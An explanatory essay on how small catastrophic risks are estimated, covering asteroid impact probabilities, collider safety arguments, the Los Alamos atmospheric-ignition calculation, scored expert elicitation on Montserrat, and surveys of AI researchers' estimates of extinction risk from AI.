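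The nearest coordinate at which the asteroid would hit the Moon is now 28 standard deviations away. On a bell curve, the chance of an error that large is less than one in 10¹⁷⁰. The true chance is much higher, because the images could have been processed wrongly. De Wit and colleagues guarded against such mistakes by having three groups measure the asteroid's position separately, and the results agreed.

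### A one per cent threshold

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a UN-endorsed group of observatories and analysts, issues a warning when an object more than 10 metres across has a greater than 1% chance of hitting Earth. On 29 January 2025 it issued one for the asteroid 2024 YR4, its first such warning outside an exercise. Space agencies' separate guideline for planning a deflection mission requires an impact chance above 1%, a size above 50 metres and a possible impact within 50 years. 2024 YR4 also met those conditions, but on 5 February the agencies' advisory group decided to wait until the asteroid faded from view, expected in late April or May, because the estimate would be better by then and little time would be lost.

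IAWN's one per cent warning threshold is 10,000 times the usual de minimis threshold of one in a million. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) described a remaining chance of one in 26,000 as "no significant potential" for an impact, although that is nearly 40 times one in a million. But one in a million usually refers to the risk to a single person, while the asteroid figures give the chance of an impact anywhere on Earth. An asteroid about 60 metres across could devastate a city, but most people would be far from the impact. IAWN's threshold also triggers only a warning and more observations, and a high threshold makes sense when better information is easy to get and will arrive soon.

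The estimates were good enough for this purpose, though less exact than they looked. NASA, ESA and the Italian centre NEODyS each used their own methods to calculate the probability. In late January they got 0.5%, 0.99% and 0.89%, and their peak figures were 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. Analysts had to decide how much to trust each observation, since some observatories reported no error estimates and others used outdated star catalogues. A factor of two can change the day on which an asteroid crosses the threshold, but it is very small compared with the factor of more than ten million between the two estimates of a laboratory influenza pandemic.

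The record of near misses is almost no evidence for or against the percentages. The only other asteroid to come close to 3% was Apophis, which peaked at 2.7% in 2004. Astronomers ruled out that impact within days, after finding the asteroid in images taken three months before its discovery. If both peak figures were right, there was still a 94% chance that neither asteroid would hit.

Much better evidence comes from predictions of where asteroids will be, which astronomers check constantly. When the Webb telescope observed 2024 YR4 after eight months in which nobody could see it, the asteroid was within half a standard deviation of its predicted position. In October 2008, astronomers discovered a small asteroid about 19 hours before it reached Earth and correctly predicted that it would come down over northern Sudan.

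### How often the large ones hit

Analysts cannot calculate the orbits of undiscovered asteroids, so they need to know how often objects of each size hit Earth. Large impacts are too rare to count directly. Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates for extinction from AI but accept them for asteroids. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to large ones, but they argue that this method does not work for AI.

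In 2002 Peter Brown and colleagues published the best-known extrapolation of this kind. US military satellites had recorded about 300 explosions in the atmosphere over eight and a half years, from objects roughly one to ten metres across. Brown's team found that the number of impacts per year with an energy of at least *E* kilotons of TNT was about

*N* = 3.7 × *E*^(−0.9)

An impact with ten times the energy is therefore about eight times as rare. The table applies the formula to larger and larger objects.

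| Energy | Comparable event | Average interval from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kilotons | A bright explosion high in the atmosphere | 1 year |
| 500 kilotons | Chelyabinsk, Russia, 2013 | 73 years |
| 10 megatons | Tunguska, Siberia, 1908 | 1,100 years |
| 70,000 megatons | An asteroid 1 km across | 3 million years |

The formula works reasonably well for explosions at least as large as Chelyabinsk, which injured more than 1,500 people. It predicts one or two in a little over a century, and there were two, Tunguska and Chelyabinsk. But the last row extends the formula to energies more than a million times greater than any the satellites recorded, where it is probably wrong. Telescope surveys suggest that an asteroid at least 1 km across hits about once in 500,000 years, six times as often as the formula predicts.

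Astronomers can correct this extrapolation because they can count the large asteroids before any hit. They calculate the impact rate from the number of asteroids and their orbits, and compare it with the Moon's crater record. A toxicologist who extrapolates from high doses of benzene to low ones has no second source of evidence like this.

Surveying the asteroids also lowers the estimated probability. At a rate of one impact every 500,000 years, the chance of one in the next century would be one in 5,000. But astronomers have found about 95% of the asteroids of this size that come near Earth, and none of those is on course to hit in the next century. If the undiscovered 5% are typical of asteroids this size, the chance falls to about one in 100,000.

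### Cosmic rays and colliders

Astronomers can at least watch asteroids hit. Nobody has seen a particle accelerator destroy a planet, and physicists had to argue from other evidence that it would not happen. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, started up in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, in 2008. Both drive beams of particles into each other at almost the speed of light. Before each one opened, some people feared one of the following accidents:

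- The collisions could make a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert ordinary atoms into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.
- They could tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- They could create a tiny black hole that would grow inside the Earth instead of evaporating.

The main safety argument relies on cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly hit Earth, the Moon and the stars, some with more energy than any accelerator can produce. If such collisions were dangerous, these bodies should have been destroyed long ago. In 2008, five physicists who reviewed the LHC's safety for CERN, the laboratory that runs it, estimated that cosmic-ray collisions with Earth had already equalled about 100,000 LHC research programmes.

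By the rule of three, 100,000 trials without a disaster give an upper bound on the risk of only one in 33,000. With 6.7 billion people alive in 2008, a risk at that bound would mean about 200,000 expected deaths. The physicists could reach a much lower bound by counting collisions on other stars. They estimated that natural collisions across the visible universe had been equivalent to about 10³¹ LHC programmes.

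In these natural experiments, a cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so the debris flies on at great speed and might pass through a planet harmlessly. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the debris can be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

In 1999, Arnon Dar and two colleagues estimated the risk from strangelets at RHIC by looking at cosmic rays that collide in open space. Their argument, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg summarise it in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), is that some strangelets from those collisions would be slow, magnetic fields would slow others, and new stars would eventually absorb them and explode. The number of exploding stars that astronomers see therefore limits how often strangelets can form. Dar's team concluded that the risk was below two in a billion per year of RHIC operation.

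Brookhaven's review panel, led by the physicist Wit Busza, relied mainly on theoretical reasons why a dangerous strangelet should not exist. It also set an upper bound on the risk, based on the Moon's survival through billions of years of exposure to cosmic rays.

The physicist Adrian Kent criticised both papers in 2004 for treating such bounds as reassuring. Over ten years, the bound from Dar's team comes to two in 100 million, which allows up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. The Busza panel's most cautious bound allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argued that the standards regulators use for radiation would require a risk below about one in 10¹⁵ per year, even without counting future generations. He also found mistakes in how different versions of the papers stated the probabilities.

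Kent's multiplication gives the highest expected number of deaths consistent with the astronomical evidence, and the true expected number could well be zero. But he was right that an upper bound isn't reassuring just because it is small. If a regulator had required a bound of one in 10¹⁵, the case for safety would have had to rely almost entirely on theoretical arguments.

In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found another gap in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. They used the Earth's age instead. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed fairly late. With this correction, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

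In 2008, Giddings and Mangano gave several arguments that black holes made at the LHC would be safe, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. According to several physical theories, tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, those made by cosmic rays should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped them, so its survival would be evidence of safety. If they somehow lost their charge as well, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

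### When the argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues accept that a safety report may reason well and still give the wrong probability. What a report calculates is the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*)

In the earlier example of model uncertainty, the calculated risk was one in a billion, and the chance of a serious mistake and the chance of disaster after one were both one in 1,000. The formula gives

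P(*X*) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. Almost all of that comes from the second term, so improving the original calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make practically no difference.

The correction hardly matters for larger probabilities. A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw would barely have changed the 3.1% estimate for 2024 YR4, but it could have mattered when the estimate was 0.004%. If the chance of impact given a flaw was still 3%, the second term would have added 0.003% and nearly doubled the total. This is a good reason for three centres to do the calculation.

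Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often experts make mistakes. Journals had retracted about six in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions were for honest errors. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, and hospital staff got drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time.

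Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. The argument in the strangelet paper by Dar's team has about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would mean about a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. That is more than a million times the annual risk the paper calculated.

None of this directly measures how often collider safety reports are wrong. Physicists with months to check their work should make fewer mistakes than a nurse on a busy ward, and most of the errors in the journal sample were rounding or copying errors that would not overturn a conclusion. But many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. One in 1,000 seems a reasonable guess for the chance that a carefully reviewed report has a serious flaw.

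The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. In the table, the calculated risk stays at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw stays at one in 1,000.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910 million |

A flaw in a proof of safety does not show that a machine is dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the reasoning about RHIC, their bound on the risk was lower than the one from Dar's team. Someone who finds strangelets far-fetched on other grounds could reasonably choose the last row, in which case the correction hardly matters.

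Ord and colleagues are more cautious. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then even with only a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the safety report, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had shown that it was, and concluded that the report alone did not justify starting the LHC.

Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for error nearly always raises a calculated risk of one in a billion, because a risk that small has almost no room to fall. This is their reply to the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well mean the risk is lower. Another objection is that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. They answer that there is no known way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel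 out. That works for pencils, but it doesn't settle how plausible a mechanism has to be before the risks stop cancelling, which is what people disagreed about with the LHC.

They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the overall estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's.

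Their most practical advice is to find separate arguments for the same conclusion. If three arguments each have an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. But arguments can share a cause of failure. The arguments about black holes draw on different evidence, including observations of dense stars, yet they all depend to some extent on current theories of gravity. Having three experts check one calculation protects against arithmetic mistakes, but it doesn't help if they all believe the same false theory.

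### "Three in a million"

Physicists had faced a similar question in the summer of 1942, when Edward Teller suggested to a group working under Robert Oppenheimer that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran that part of the bomb project.

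According to an interview by the novelist Pearl Buck, published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of this had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance turned out to be slightly less. Three in a million was therefore his limit, an early de minimis threshold for human extinction, though people often cite it as his estimate of the chance. In his memoir, published three years before the interview, Compton gives no number. He writes that he and Oppenheimer agreed never to build the bomb unless the calculations showed firmly that it could not explode the air or the sea.

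The Los Alamos physicists did not calculate a probability. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compares how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. Even assuming that nitrogen reacts far more readily than anyone had reason to expect, they found that the losses were greater at every temperature. The margin was smallest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the air would lose energy about 1.6 times as fast as it gained it. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to anything like that temperature. In 1976 Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem during the war, wrote that ignition had never been a matter of probability because it was simply impossible.

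Converting a safety margin of 1.6 into a probability requires knowing how wrong the inputs might be. In 1954, Los Alamos physicists predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers' model had left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. An error of that size would exceed a margin of 1.6, although the report on the atmosphere had overstated the reaction of concern as a precaution.

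Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended by calling further work highly desirable, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. If the argument was sound, the chance of igniting the atmosphere was zero. Any figure above zero, including one slightly below three in a million, could only have been someone's estimate of the chance that they were wrong.

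## Volcanoes and other hazards: expert judgement that is scored

Volcanologists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, like the Los Alamos physicists, have had to give probabilities that depend partly on their own judgement. Nobody knows how well the physicists judged the chance that they were wrong, but there is more evidence about how well the volcanologists judge. They answered test questions with known answers, and analysts gave more weight to the estimates of those who did well. The analysts later compared 110 of the group's forecasts with what the volcano did, and most beat a simple baseline.

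### An island with an erupting volcano

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat began erupting in July 1995 after about 400 years of quiet. About 12,000 people lived on the island, and the greatest danger was pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill almost everyone in their path. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes two earlier failures on nearby islands. As many as 29,000 people died in the 1902 eruption on Martinique, partly because political priorities came before public safety. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated a large population for months, but the expected eruption never developed and the scientists quarrelled in public. After Guadeloupe, Aspinall and his colleague Gordon Woo proposed a formal way of collecting volcanologists' opinions in a crisis, and Montserrat was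 the first place to use one.

A committee of scientists has advised the authorities since 2003, when it replaced an earlier panel. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, explain that it usually met every six months. Members studied the monitoring data, computer models and the records of similar volcanoes, discussed 10 to 30 things that the volcano might do in the following year, and then gave each a probability and a range. On one occasion, the committee gave a 34% chance, with a range from 6% to 66%, that the next significant development would be new lava within a year.

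Analysts put the combined probabilities into an event tree, much like the ones for reactors, and ran thousands of simulations to estimate how many people would die. In January 1998, *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat* (Baxter, Woo and Pomonis, 1998) gave the first full results, for the 4,089 people then on the island.

| Where people live | Chance of at least one death in six months | Chance of 10 or more deaths |
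|---|---|---|
| As in November 1997 | 9–13% | 1.0–1.5% |
| Nobody inside the exclusion zone | 0.35–0.5% | 0.26–0.35% |
| Everyone in the far north | 0.12–0.15% | 0.04% |

The comparison between the rows is more reliable than any single row, because all three use the same volcanic probabilities. Even if the scientists had overestimated every hazard by a factor of three, keeping people out of the exclusion zone would still have removed most of the risk.

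Baxter and colleagues put the risk to an individual in the north below one in 100,000 per year, a level that England's chief medical officer classed as minimal. Over 70 years, a risk of one in 100,000 per year adds up to 700 times the one-in-a-million threshold for waste sites. Aspinall and Wadge report that neither Montserrat nor anywhere else had set a tolerable level of volcanic risk, so officials had to decide how to act on the estimates.

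### Cooke's classical model

The committee combined its members' estimates using a method that Roger Cooke and colleagues at Delft University of Technology published in 1988. Cooke called it the classical model because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to test with classical statistics. Experts answer both the target questions, which the decision-maker cares about, and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn.

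For each question, an expert gives three figures. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The first and third figures therefore form a 90% range, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

If an expert answers ten calibration questions, we expect about one miss. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, calculate that a well-calibrated expert has a 7% chance of three or more misses, a 1% chance of four or more and a 0.2% chance of five or more. Suppose that an expert's ranges catch the truth in only 4 of the 10 questions. The chance that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly is the chance of six or more misses:

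Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10−*k*), for *k* from 6 to 10, = 0.00015

or about 1.5 times in 10,000. Bad luck is a poor explanation for such a result, and the expert's ranges are almost certainly too narrow or in the wrong place.

The calibration score also takes account of where the true values fall. An expert's three figures divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Call these expected shares *p*₁ to *p*₄, and let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the shares that the analysts actually find in *N* questions. The discrepancy between them is

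*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *sᵢ* × ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

and the calibration score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would have a discrepancy at least this large:

*C* = P(χ² ≥ 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*))

where χ² follows the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which any statistics program can supply. The score runs from 0 to 1. Here are two imaginary experts who each answer ten questions.

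| | Below the 5% figure | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% figure | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.0018 |

Expert B's ranges contain 4 of the 10 true values. Her score is not exactly 0.00015 because it uses all four intervals and the chi-squared formula is only approximate with so few questions.

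An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, which would be of little use to anyone. The information score therefore rewards narrow ones. The analyst picks a background range a little wider than all the experts' answers and usually treats every value in it as equally likely. If an expert's four intervals take up shares *r*₁ to *r*₄ of that range, her information score for the question is

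Σ *pᵢ* × ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*)

One Montserrat test question asked what percentage of deaths pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide. Suppose Expert A answers 10, 30 and 70, Expert B answers 20, 30 and 50, and the background range is 0 to 100. Expert A's answers divide the range into intervals that cover 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% of it, which gives her a score of 0.29. Expert B's answers are closer together and score 0.86.

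An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her average information score, unless her calibration score is below a cut-off, in which case her weight is zero. If the scores above are typical of the two experts, the products are 0.197 and 0.0015, and Expert A gets 99.2% of the weight. Suppose Expert A puts the chance of a large collapse at 5% and Expert B puts it at 60%. The combined probability is 32.5% with equal weights, 5.4% with performance weights, and 5% if the cut-off excludes Expert B.

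As in this example, calibration matters far more than information. In most studies the experts' information scores differ by a factor of about three, while their calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so an expert cannot make up for poor calibration by giving very narrow ranges.

The cut-off is meant to encourage experts to state what they really believe, because with a suitable value, doing so gets them the best score in the long run. The theory does not specify the value, so the software usually tries several and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions.

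Analysts can also make the scoring more lenient. Over the first nine or ten years on Montserrat, more than 70 scientists and technical staff took the test, and the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Aspinall shows that the ratio falls to 27 if the formula treats the test as a third of its real length, a result he says participants often find easier to tolerate. The same change would raise the two imaginary experts' calibration scores to 0.92 and 0.17, although Expert B would be no better at judging. In a British study of dam safety, the analysts made sure at least six of the 11 experts kept some weight, which changed the results only modestly. Still, anyone who wants to check an elicited probability should ask who chose these settings and why.

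### How the forecasts fared

The first results were mixed. Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) called the method experimental. Fifteen scientists had estimated how long the eruption would last, and their average was 2.4 years. The observatory warned readers not to take this literally because it saw no rational basis for predicting the eruption's length. The last significant activity came in February 2010, nearly 13 years later, which was far beyond the average but within the scientists' range of up to about 50 years. Early assessments also gave a 10% chance of a significant explosion. One happened in September 1996, and the scientists did not recognise the build-up. This single case is little evidence about the forecasters' accuracy, because events with a 10% probability do sometimes happen.

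A better test needs many forecasts and a scoring rule. The committee's analysts used the Brier score, which is common in weather forecasting. If *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score for a single forecast is

(*f* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect. The skill score compares this with the score of some simple baseline forecast:

skill = 1 − (score of the forecast)/(score of the baseline)

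Suppose the committee gives an event a 34% probability and the baseline is 50%. If the event does not happen, the committee scores 0.116 and the baseline 0.25, so the committee's skill is 0.54. If the event does happen, the committee scores 0.436 and its skill is −0.74.

In *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013), 84 of the 110 forecasts had positive skill, including 61 of the 75 that dealt with threats to life. Aspinall takes the failures among those 75 as a sign that the committee was cautious.

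This is evidence of skill, but weaker than the totals suggest. Aspinall and Wadge describe the baseline only as "uninformed". If that means 50%, any forecast on the correct side of 50% beats it, and somebody who gave every disaster a 5% chance would look skilful in any year with few disasters. Past frequencies from similar volcanoes would be a harder baseline to beat. The 110 forecasts are also not independent, because they all concern one volcano.

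The volcano has killed nobody since June 1997, when a flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. Aspinall and Wadge say that several later flows came closer to populated areas and could easily have hurt people if officials had not updated the access restrictions. That is good evidence that the restrictions protected people, but it does not show that the probabilities were right. Few decisions to move the zone's boundaries can be traced to particular advice from the committee, and the observatory gave the daily guidance.

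The committee now meets once a year. In December 2023 it told the public that the chance of explosions or pyroclastic flows in the next year "remains low", according to *Montserrat Volcano Observatory*, a page by COMET, a British research group whose members sit on the committee. After the November 2025 meeting, the Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30* reported that activity was still low.

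### Performance weights or equal weights

Giving every expert the same weight is simpler, and the reactor panels of the late 1980s did that. Researchers can test whether Cooke's weights do better, because analysts have used his method in dozens of other studies. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 of these studies from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. They left out Montserrat because its panels shared so many members.

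In a typical study, the best expert's calibration score was about 890,000 times the worst expert's. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, but this comparison favours performance weights because the researchers judged both on the same questions they had used to set the performance weights.

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, was the first to raise this objection. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and checked the forecast for the missing question. Performance weights did better in only 9 of the 14 studies he tried. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do better in at least 9 of 14 studies about 21% of the time, so his result was no real evidence in their favour. Lin and Cheng later extended the analysis to 40 studies and found that performance weights did worse on new questions than on the ones used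 to set them.

Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions in each study and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. They multiplied calibration by information to get one score. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, the chance of this result would be about one in 1,000.

However, performance weights won because their ranges were narrower. On the held-back questions, their calibration score was only about 75% of the score with equal weights, while their information score was about double. Someone who wants a precise estimate will probably prefer performance weights, but a regulator who needs an upper bound may reasonably prefer equal weights, because a risk above the stated range could do much more harm than an unnecessarily wide range.

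An earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues is more favourable to performance weights. In 74% of its 75 million test predictions, the middle estimate from performance weights was closer to the true value than the one from equal weights. Those predictions came from dividing the same 45 or so studies in every possible way, so they provide much less evidence than 75 million separate forecasts would. Cooke has an obvious interest in his own method succeeding, but critics can check his work. The expert data up to 2006 have been public since 2008 (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi 2019).

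### Other protocols

In the older Delphi method, experts give their estimates and reasons, see what the others said, and revise their answers over several rounds, ideally moving towards agreement. Early versions asked for a single figure with no range, so nobody could tell how unsure the experts were. Experts can also agree because they defer to a forceful colleague. A 1999 review by Clemen and Robert Winkler found that groups tend to do better than one expert, but that simply averaging their estimates seems to work better than trying to reach agreement through discussion.

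In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts discuss a question but don't have to agree on an answer. They first study the question and give private estimates with ranges. They then see everyone's answers without names and discuss the differences. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these second estimates. Ecologists have used the protocol for questions such as how a threatened species will fare. Analysts can add test questions if they want to weight the experts.

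The main guidelines for earthquakes at US nuclear sites come from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published them in 1997. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review of reactor risk, led the committee. The guidelines describe four levels of study, from a small team reviewing the literature to large panels holding several workshops. In the larger studies, specialists argue for their preferred models, other experts evaluate them, and independent reviewers follow the work from the start. The goal is to represent the full range of views that informed specialists could defend. Aspinall notes that such methods typically give all experts equal weight.

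Cooke's method gives more weight to the experts who judge best, while the SSHAC guidelines are meant to ensure that every respectable theory is included. If one expert in ten holds the correct theory of an earthquake fault but gives badly calibrated answers to the test questions, the cut-off in Cooke's method could remove that theory from the result.

### When to ask experts

In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014), an engineer who works on public policy, argues that an agency should use the best available research first, and turn to elicitation only if it still will not know enough to decide in time. He warns that elicitation is not a cheap replacement for research. By this standard, OSHA would have been wrong to poll experts about benzene before analysing the leukaemia studies, but it could have asked them afterwards which dose-response curve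 was most plausible at very low doses.

Colson and Cooke add that there is no need to ask experts about something scientists can measure, such as the speed of light, and no point in asking when a field has no relevant expertise or measurements. A good subject is the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which could be measured in theory but not in practice. They also cite Morgan's warning that nobody may be able to predict an outcome that depends heavily on human behaviour. The Montserrat committee was better placed to forecast the volcano's behaviour than it would have been to predict how many residents would obey an evacuation order.

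The US Environmental Protection Agency has studied elicitation because it often has to make important decisions while the science is uncertain. It has used the method to estimate how many deaths fine particles in the air cause. That estimate matters because avoided deaths make up as much as 90% of the benefits in the agency's analyses of proposed air rules. The agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), which outside experts reviewed in draft, gives the task force's opinions and is not binding.

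A formal method may still fail to persuade decision-makers. After the Gulf War of 1991, Kuwait claimed compensation for deaths it attributed to the war's effects on health. Six experts gave best estimates of 13, 32, 54, 110, 164 and 2,874 deaths. Weighting the experts equally gave 82 deaths (90% range 18 to 400), and weighting them by performance gave 35 (range 16 to 54). According to Aspinall, the UN commission that heard the claim rejected this evidence as "not actual data".

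That seems too sweeping, because the experts' test scores were data about how well they judged. But the commission had some reason to be wary of the narrower range, which excluded the best estimates of four of the six experts. Its accuracy also depended on whether the experts who did well on the test questions were better at estimating deaths in Kuwait.

### From test questions to unknown quantities

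All performance weighting depends on this assumption. Aspinall calls it fundamental and says that test questions should closely resemble the target questions. The Montserrat questions were only a rough match. Analysts drew them up hastily in the first weeks of the crisis, and one asked for the published cost of a well-known evacuation. Judging how unsure to be about a published figure may be a different skill from judging how unsure to be about magma several kilometres underground.

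Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time on test questions, but there is an even chance that her skill does not carry over to the target question. If it does not, her range has only a 40% chance of containing the truth. The overall chance is then

(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.65

The range she calls 90% is really a 65% range. The even chance in this calculation is itself a guess, and her test results cannot improve it.

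Cross-validation does not settle the matter either, because it only shows whether skill carries over from some calibration questions to others in the same set. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers can rarely test the forecasts that mattered, because the true values seldom become known. Montserrat is a valuable exception, since the answers to many of the target questions became known from the volcano's behaviour within a year.

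Experts can also share a false belief that the test questions don't cover. Around 2011, Canadian researchers gathered specialists on a virus called XMRV, which some studies had found in human blood. The researchers scored the specialists on 15 test questions and used the results to weight their estimates. The combined estimate was that one in 279 American adults carried the virus, or more than 800,000 people. Individual estimates ranged from one in 12 to one in 305,500, and the group thought the combined figure reasonable. Scientists later concluded that the virus had come from laboratory contamination and that there was no sign of it spreading among people. The researchers had asked how common the infection was, assuming that it existed, so no set of weights could have corrected the answer. Ord and colleagues raised the same problem about collider safety, where the probability is correct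 only if the argument behind it is sound.

Very small probabilities are the hardest to support in this way. In December 1997 the Montserrat scientists had to consider an eruption about 100 times as intense as the largest explosion so far. They had found no sign that one had occurred on the island in roughly the past 30,000 years. Worldwide, about 1,500 volcanoes produced one such eruption every 25 years, an average of one per 37,500 years for each volcano. Many of the scientists thought that this volcano was the wrong type for such an eruption, but they would not call it impossible, since a volcano's first very large eruption has no precedent there. They could start from the worldwide rate and had reasons to adjust it, but they had no test of how well they made such adjustments.

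Calibration questions can hardly test an expert's estimates of very small probabilities. In the classical model, experts give 5%, 50% and 95% figures, so a good score supports an expert's claims about events with a probability of one in 20. It doesn't show that she can tell a one-in-10,000 risk from a one-in-a-million risk. By the rule of three, checking that the events she calls one in a million are that rare would take about three million such forecasts, with none of the events happening.

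## Human extinction from AI: surveys and forecasting tournaments

The volcanologists on Montserrat learned within a year how most of their forecasts had turned out. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way, because nobody would be left if it happened. People still publish estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In the same week the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

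Surveys and tournaments collect judgements like these from many people. The best-known median estimates range from 0.38% to 10%. Whether a regulator could use them depends on how the organisers obtained them.

### Thousands of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, Katja Grace and her colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, about 20,000 people, and offered to pay them. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the team's paper on the survey, describes this as the largest sample of its kind.

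One question, which set no deadline, asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered this version. The mean is so much higher because some researchers gave very high answers, up to 100%. Other respondents got slightly different versions, one of them limited to the next hundred years, and the medians were 5% or 10%. Newspapers reported this as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes, although some respondents may have been thinking of a future in which people survive without any power.

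AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18%, 1,489 people answered the question, and about a tenth of those invited took part. Researchers may have become more worried, but the rise is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. A median can therefore jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents near the middle change their minds.

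Critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so campaigners cannot have produced the result. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia also took part less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk.

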